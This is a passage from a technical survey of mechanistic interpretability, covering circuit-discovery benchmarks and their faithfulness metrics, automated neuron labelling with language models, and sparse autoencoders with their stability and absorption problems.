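Each of these papers used its own tests, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark with four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, which consists of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model was trained to do IOI with a known circuit, so researchers can check edges directly. The final scores come from a hidden test set, which for IOI contains names that are not in the public data.

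The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference between the original and corrupted prompts' right answers, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge patched. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. To avoid depending on one threshold, each method supplies circuits C_k that keep at most a fraction k of the edges, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%. Two metrics summarise the results:

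CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because leaving out parts that lower the right answer's logit makes a circuit outperform the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the model, so 0 is best. The table gives CMD for a selection of methods, and in the last column the AUC for recovering the known circuit.

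| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC (hard), Llama | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
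| Trained masks (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too much memory | 0.74 |

EAP-IG performed best on average on both metrics, although plain EAP beat it on CMD in two of these columns. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on too few examples, since it is so slow, and because, like EAP, it assumes that edges act independently. An AUC of 0.81 means that a real edge outranks a false one 81% of the time. This is far better than chance, but false edges vastly outnumber real ones in most models, so many false edges could still rank near the top.

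Low CMD scores also need careful interpretation, because the integral gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size. Half of its range covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, which are too large to read in practice. A method could score about 0.03 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they had 3% of the edges, which is nearly 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

### Better selection from the same scores

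A 2025 competition used the benchmark to look for improvements. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) left EAP-IG's scores mostly unchanged but changed how edges are chosen from them. They computed the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data (bootstrapping). On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others, so the method could not reliably determine whether they helped or hurt the task. The team filtered out these edges.

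They also replaced the usual greedy selection, which works backwards from the output, with an integer linear program. This optimisation looks for the set of up to k edges with the highest total score, while requiring every component used to have both an input and an output.

On the validation data, bootstrapping alone improved CPR for all six combinations of model and task, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Integer programming alone improved it for only two. Bootstrapping often worsened CMD, and integer programming improved it only slightly, in combination with a minimum share of positive edges. On the public test data, that combination reduced CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for IOI in GPT-2 small but increased it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma.

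In early experiments, integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores themselves are the weak point. Integer programming also becomes too slow for models with many edges.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that another team got the best CPR results by averaging the scores of three EAP variants and edge pruning. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. The result is good for finding parts that promote the right answer but less impressive as a description of the model, since the circuits exceed the model's own logit difference by an even wider margin.

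### Faithfulness scores that depend on the test

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on how faithfulness is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved in computing a score, including whether to disable components or edges, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token position. No two of the seven published analyses they compared had made the same six choices.

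Miller and colleagues then retested the hand-found IOI circuit, which had scored 87% in its original test. When they disabled edges instead of whole components, still at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Other combinations of settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Averaging the percentages for each prompt also gave a much higher score than taking the percentage of the averages. Scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

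Some of this variation arises because the two tests require the circuit to do different tasks. Averages from similar prompts preserve the information that a name should come next, but zeros remove it.

This also explains ACDC's poor results with corrupted activations on the two models compiled from programs. In one of those models, an edge carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt, so patching it has no effect. Zeroing it does break the model, and the answer key included the edge because the key was based on zeroing. With an answer key based on patching, Miller and colleagues got perfect recovery from ACDC and both older methods.

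### Circuits that change between runs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much the circuit would change if someone repeated the search. They first used exact patching on GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect, so an edge's importance varies between prompts even without approximation error. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

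They then resampled each dataset 100 times and ran EAP-IG on every version. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score 0.33. The table gives the average index and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

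| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 1B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Greater-Than | not reported | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The overall average was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 in such a test. Only one of the eight combinations passed, and its circuit consisted of a single edge in nearly all the settings they tried.

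The Llama results may exaggerate the problem. Most of those circuits had fewer than 30 edges, and on two of the tasks they gave a different answer from the model on most prompts, so they were bad circuits. Circuits from newly generated datasets were also more alike, with an average index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. But even for IOI in GPT-2 small, the most favourable case in the field, two resampled runs shared only about 80% of their edges.

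Changing the settings had a larger effect. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges. Another returned 10, using the median of the prompts' scores instead of their sum, and corrupted activations instead of averages. The index was 0.086, which means the two circuits shared three edges. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness is no reason to prefer either.

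There does seem to be a stable core. When the team varied all the settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 80%. The search reliably rules out most of the model, but its choice among the remaining edges varies with the settings.

In contrast, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) state in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that EAP, EAP-IG and a related method produce "highly stable circuits across data resamples". Part of the disagreement may arise because their introductory example scores components rather than edges, and lists of components overlap more easily. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, circuits for different tasks always had a Jaccard index of at least 0.25 for components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15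 for edges.

### Using the result of a single run

A high score from one run of EAP or EAP-IG is a reason to patch that edge directly. Patching the top 50 edges takes about 50 more forward passes per batch of prompts, a tiny fraction of what ACDC needs, and replaces the most important estimates with measurements. A low score is much weaker evidence, because the metric may be flat at the points where the method took the slope. It is risky to conclude from a single run that the model does not use an edge, or that two models use different circuits because their lists differ.

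Resampling also takes little compute. The final score is an average over prompt pairs, so a user can store the score for each pair and recompute the average on resampled sets without running the model again. Edges that keep their sign and stay near the top of the ranking across these sets are better candidates than those that appear there only once. But resampling won't expose an edge whose slope is misleading on every prompt, as in the tanh example, because its score will be wrong in every set.

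## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Circuit search finds the parts of a model that matter for a task, but people still have to work out what each part does. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate that step for single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to write a short description, or *label*, for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Each label is a claim about what kind of text activates the neuron. The method needs no task or pairs of prompts.

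### Explain, simulate and score

GPT-2 XL is the subject model here. GPT-4 is both the explainer model and the *simulator*, which predicts the neuron's activations from the label alone. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it, the procedure for each neuron is roughly this:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 in which the neuron activates most strongly.
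2. Show the explainer texts from this set, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and ask for a short label, such as "days of the week".
3. Give the simulator the label and some further text, and have it predict the activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

This correlation is the *simulation score*. If a is the real activation on a token and s the simulated one, the score is

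Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages over all tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the real activations scores about 0.

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(48 × 80), or about 62, so the score is 0.97, which is almost perfect even though the label misses one of the two tokens on which the neuron fires. Correlation depends mostly on getting the largest activations right. It also doesn't depend on scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 on the third token would give the same score.

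A false alarm can lower the score much more. If the simulator also predicted 10 on the fourth token, where the neuron is inactive, the score would fall to 0.53. But a label that is too broad loses points only if the scoring texts include something it wrongly covers.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure, the *ablation score*, which involves intervening on the subject model. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. The score is

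1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

so a label gets 1 if its predictions leave the output intact, and 0 if they are no better than a constant. This is expensive to compute. The team mostly used the correlation instead, having found it a reasonable proxy.

A label that does well on either score is still not a claim about mechanism. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the labels describe only how a neuron responds to text, not its effects on later computation. For example, one neuron that activates on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word, and another might help it count sentences, but both could get the same label.

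### Most labels scored poorly

The explanations had an average score of 0.151, and scores in most layers clustered near zero. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and a later count found about 1,700, or 0.6% of all neurons. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger subject models. They rose only slowly as the explainer became more capable, which was discouraging for a method meant to scale to the largest models. A low score has at least two possible causes: GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or the neuron may respond to too many unrelated things for any short label to fit.

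GPT-4 was part of the problem, since people wrote better labels than it did. People also outperformed the models as simulators. The team worried that the explainer and simulator might share a code that people could not read, which would let a label score well without being informative. To check, they asked people to compare labels, and people tended to prefer the ones with higher scores.

Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its labels using counterexamples. GPT-4 suggested texts that might show a label to be wrong, the team ran GPT-2 XL on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label using the real activations. The research group EleutherAI describes a case that shows why this helps. If a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad. Texts that strongly activate the unit will not reveal the error, but a sentence like "The bus will stop here" would. Research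 agents have since extended this idea by designing their own experiments.

### Testing the most confident labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used two tests to assess whether high-scoring labels were correct. The observational test checks whether the neuron fires on all the inputs that fit the label and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the neuron carries the concept in a way that affects the model's output.

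For the observational test, the researchers randomly selected 300 of the 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. To find activations that the label did not predict, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label.

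| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fired | 0.64 |
| Recall | Share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two | 0.56 |

Even for the most confident labels, the neuron stayed inactive on 36% of the inputs that should have activated it, and half of the inputs that did activate it were unrelated to the label. The labels were still far from random, since labels paired with the wrong neurons had an F1 of zero.

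The figures depend on what counts as firing. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas the labels describe strong activations. That choice probably makes recall look worse than a higher threshold would, but it makes precision look better, because even a faint response to a fitting word counts as a success. The choice of threshold is therefore unlikely to explain the low precision of 36%.

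Some of the errors were systematic. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days that did not follow "on". GPT-4's label apparently described the most common kind of word in that position but left out the position itself. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about as strongly on words like "major" and "enormous". Among 100 labels they inspected, Huang and colleagues found at least six whose neurons also responded to the opposite concept. Most of the unexpected activations, however, were on unrelated inputs that formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

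Among these 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All of them had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and a range this narrow makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, the result gives no reason to trust a label that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Each score came from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. The score will reflect this only if "2001" appears in the sample, and if one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding it in five random texts is

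1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

GPT-4's labels can also be vague. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that covers pasta, or only cheese and tomatoes. A vague label is harder to refute, and different simulators may interpret it differently.

### Whether the neurons carry the concept

The intervention test uses prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". Huang and colleagues ran the model on this prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. This is activation patching with a more specific prediction, because the output has to change to a particular answer.

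A single neuron rarely has much effect, so the team tested groups. They chose six concepts (numbers, verbs, places, personal names, expressions of time and plurals), which together cover 27% of all the labels, and built two tasks for each. Then they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on:

- by how confidently GPT-4's labels connected them to the concept
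- by how well their activations separated words for the concept from other words in the test prompts
- at random

On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance, but still much worse than the activation-based ranking. Although that ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, its success shows that relevant neurons existed and that the labels failed to identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for about 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which a single neuron could change the answer.

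The labels were little better than a random list as a guide to which neurons to edit to remove a behaviour. This result does not refute Bills and colleagues, who had not claimed that their labels identified causes.

### Reading only the strongest activations

Many of these errors arise in the first step, where GPT-4 receives only the 20 texts out of 50,000 that activate the neuron most. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on legal terms, which appear in one text in 1,000, and moderately on recipes, which appear in one in 100. The 50,000 texts include 50 with legal terms and 500 with recipes. The top 20 all contain legal terms, so GPT-4 writes "legal terms", a label that fits only 9% of the texts that activate the neuron.

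The simulation score is unlikely to expose the mistake. The five top texts used for scoring also contain legal terms, and there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five random texts is a recipe. If none is, the label could score very well.

Bills and colleagues made this choice because most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations to explain, and because the explainer did better with strongly activating texts than with random ones. But weaker activations can matter for the model's behaviour. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on neurons whose activations were outside the top range. They also found "bible" neurons that activated on texts unrelated to the Bible.

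One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Insights* for the features of *transcoders*, which are sparse approximations of MLP layers. They sort activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, giving extra weight to the rare strong ones. For ordinary neurons, they consider it sensible to use only the strongest activations, because neuron activations are often noisy. Showing an explainer more of a neuron's weak activations therefore may not produce better labels.

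Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out another problem that wider sampling would not solve. The token on which a unit fires may not be what caused it to fire, since attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text. One of their examples is a feature that activates when the text refers to something already mentioned. An explainer given only a set of highlighted words has to infer this connection, and may instead produce a label like "variety of words on variety of topics". Their method traces which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and gives the explainer only those.

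### Explainers trained for the job

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce kept the basic procedure but trained models specifically for it. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate labels for positive and negative activations.

The team first had GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. A simulator fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B selected the best label for each neuron, and the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce labels like the selected ones. For the final database, the fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 labels per neuron, and the simulator again selected the best. The whole run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

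Much of the benefit comes from generating many labels. For one neuron, five labels scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring label described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the lowest-scoring one referred to "specific terms related to technical information". Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered scores, perhaps because the labels became less varied.

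On 100 neurons, the automated labels averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. This reverses OpenAI's finding from the year before, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. The expert, a co-author, spent under four minutes on each neuron and tried about three labels, while the explainer tried 25. The simulator had also been trained on labels similar to the explainer's. When the team used an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator instead, both scores fell by more than a third, to 0.38 and 0.34.

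The subject model, the texts and the simulator all differed between the scores of 0.151 and 0.61, so the rise also doesn't show a fourfold improvement in labels. Choi and colleagues scored each label on 20 top-activating texts and five random ones, so their scores depend even more on the strongest activations than OpenAI's did. Better training produces labels that predict those activations well, but it does little about the recipes in the example above.

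### Several labels for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, it makes sense to give it several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) do this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, compared with the 20 that Bills and colleagues used. PRISM then converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the texts into five clusters, and uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each cluster separately.

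The test of a label compares the neuron's activations on newly generated texts about the concept with its activations on ordinary text. The AUC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does. Two null baselines use labels unrelated to the neuron. The table gives AUCs for GPT-2 XL.

| Source of the five labels | Best label | Average label |
|---|---|---|
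| The neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Labels of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

GPT-4's single labels from 2023 scored 0.64 on the same test. The 0.85 is the score for the best of five labels, and taking the best of five raises the score by chance. Even when the five labels are borrowed from other neurons, the best one scores 0.65 on average. Comparing 0.85 with that figure is fairer, and the gap is still substantial. The average label in the 0.85 result's sets of five also scored 0.65, no better than GPT-4's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best label scored 0.71 and the average one 0.52, so most labels there were close to useless.

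The extra labels reveal things that a single label hides. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL's last layer as "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it might respond to only one concept. Kopf and colleagues' labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an". However, the method always produces five labels, even for a neuron with a single role. To tell whether a neuron has one role or several, the team measures how similar its five labels are. They compared this measure with human judgement on only six units, and one of the authors was the judge.

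*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of labels per neuron vary. Its explainer first writes a long description of every pattern it finds, then splits the description into single conditions and groups those with similar meanings. This gave an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend on how the grouping works, so they may not reflect a real difference between the models.

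The system then revises each label over about five rounds, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. This raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.600 to 0.663 in an early layer of Gemma. Because the system revises labels to raise their scores, some of the gain may come from fitting the texts used to calculate them. Each label's score also covers only the texts for its own concept, which is an easier test than predicting everything the neuron does.

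### Better tests and better units

Kopf's and Liu's teams both judged their labels by what activates a neuron, so neither addressed the finding that labels fail to identify the neurons that matter for the output. Judging labels this way is typical of the field. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey labeling methods in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and report that the simulation score remains the most widely used automated test, alongside less compute-intensive variants that only require a yes-or-no prediction. Their main objection is that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label.

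They think the most rigorous tests are those that measure a unit's effect on the output. For instance, a researcher might activate a neuron and check whether the output changes as expected from its label. They also call for a shared benchmark of units with agreed descriptions, similar to the one that now exists for circuits. Without one, scores from different papers are hard to compare.

Even with better labels and tests, single neurons may not be worth labelling. Bills and colleagues tried labelling directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, in one layer of GPT-2 XL. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, and adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely. Then they wrote a new label and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared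 with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Part of that gain is circular, because the procedure changes the direction to fit the label. A direction that is easy to describe also may not be one the model uses.

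## Sparse autoencoders, which propose features without names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct the subject model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training uses no descriptions or explainer model, unlike the search by Bills and colleagues for directions in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 could describe. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*. Papers on SAEs often call latents "features", which assumes that each latent matches something the subject model represents, though it may not.

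### From one activation to a few latents

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers, and computes how active each latent is:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts w, b, d and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over millions or billions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. All directions have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could evade the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions.

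Suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 0.4, c is zero and there are three latents.

| Latent | w | b | w · x + b | Activation f | Direction d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 fires. The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 0.04. The penalty is 0.4 × 4.8, or 1.92, so the loss is 1.96. Latents 1 and 2 could reconstruct x perfectly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but their larger penalty of 0.4 × 7, or 2.8, would make the loss higher.

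The penalty also keeps latent 3 below 5, the value that would reconstruct x exactly, because the loss there would be higher, at 2.0. This effect is called shrinkage, and newer designs avoid it by limiting how many latents are active instead of how large their activations are. Barez and colleagues describe three of these designs. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, a batch top-k SAE keeps an average of k per input across a batch, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

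### Anthropic's dictionaries

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096 latents.

One of the autoencoder's latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. No single neuron matches this latent, and the closest one responds to a mixture of languages. The latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different latent fires instead.

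Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the latent affects the model's output. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model predicted Arabic characters less well. SAE training uses only the activations, not the model's output, so the latent could have failed this test. But they chose this latent because it was easy to analyse, so the result is weak evidence about the other 4,095.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from this toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

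They tested some latents by *steering*, which means fixing a latent's activation at an artificial value while the model runs:

- One latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and also in images. At ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.
- Another fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English. Raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code. With a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.
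- A third fires on functions that add numbers. When the team raised it on a function that multiplies, the model gave the result for inputs 1 and 2 as 3.

The addition result is the most informative of the three because the answer changes in such a specific way. But these values lie far outside the normal range, so the results show that the direction can push the model towards a behaviour, not that the model relies on it at ordinary strengths.

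### The claim behind each latent

An SAE outputs a list of directions and, for any text, a number for each one. It doesn't name these latents, so researchers label them afterwards, usually with a language model. Even without a name, each latent suggests the representation claim that the subject model itself uses this direction as a unit. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of such features or features are only a convenient description.

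The training loss cannot show which of many possible dictionaries is right, because it measures only how well the latents reconstruct an activation, not how later layers use it. The usual measure of reconstruction is *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average activation. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, but even a much higher figure would not show that a dictionary is the right one.

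Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle).

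When all directions were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; the batch top-k SAE, for example, found 3. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

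These activations may be more crowded than real ones, which could make recovery unusually hard. They had one active direction for every five dimensions, while a typical SAE from the team's later experiments on a real model had one active latent for about every 14 dimensions. But the true directions in a real model are unknown, so researchers there would have seen only the 71%.

Steering provides better evidence, but it often has unexpected effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied 29 of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents related to social bias and politics and measured the effects on standard tests. Many effects were as expected, but others were not. Raising a latent that fires on discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering a latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while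 steering the immigration latent changed them by only 3.9%.

The team identified these latents by the text that activates them, and they point out that a latent's effects need not match that text. Steering can also put the model into states that never occur naturally, so an unexpected effect does not prove that a latent is wrong.

### Dead, duplicate, split and absorbed latents

Some latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on all of 10 million tokens.

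| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A latent for a very rare concept could be dead by this definition, but most of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary were probably unused. Barez and colleagues explain that once some latents have captured the common patterns, the others have little to contribute and may never start to fire. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Dictionaries can also contain duplicate latents that have almost the same direction. The number of latents is therefore a poor estimate of how many features the model has.

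Splitting and absorption are more serious problems than dead latents, which waste space but do not mislead anyone. *Splitting* happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A latent for the word "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is useful, or into several that only detect the word in different contexts. Dictionary size therefore partly determines what counts as one unit.

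*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting by using classifiers to detect a word's first letter from only the k most useful latents of an SAE. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Raising k from 1 to 2 greatly improved the classifier for the letter L, whose detection was split between two latents, but made little difference for N.

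*Absorption* happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose the model's activation on the word "short" is the sum of two orthogonal unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the vectors would have an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single latent has the lower penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent then does not activate on "short", even though the model represents the first letter there.

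The words that activate the "starts with S" latent all start with S, so someone who looked at them could easily miss the S words that don't activate it. A monitor built on the latent would fail on those words. *A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser dictionaries, so training a larger SAE tends to make the problem worse. Training a top-k SAE similarly encourages absorption, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

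### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, repeating the training should recover them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to make the matches as close as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

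In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a match, but with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others.

The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation pattern.

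In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as *stable* if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar direction, and as *unstable* if at most 5% did. In their main top-k SAEs, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. These results are more favourable than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because only the directions had to match, and several latents could match the same one.

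The team also compared removing a set of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on the reconstructed activations.

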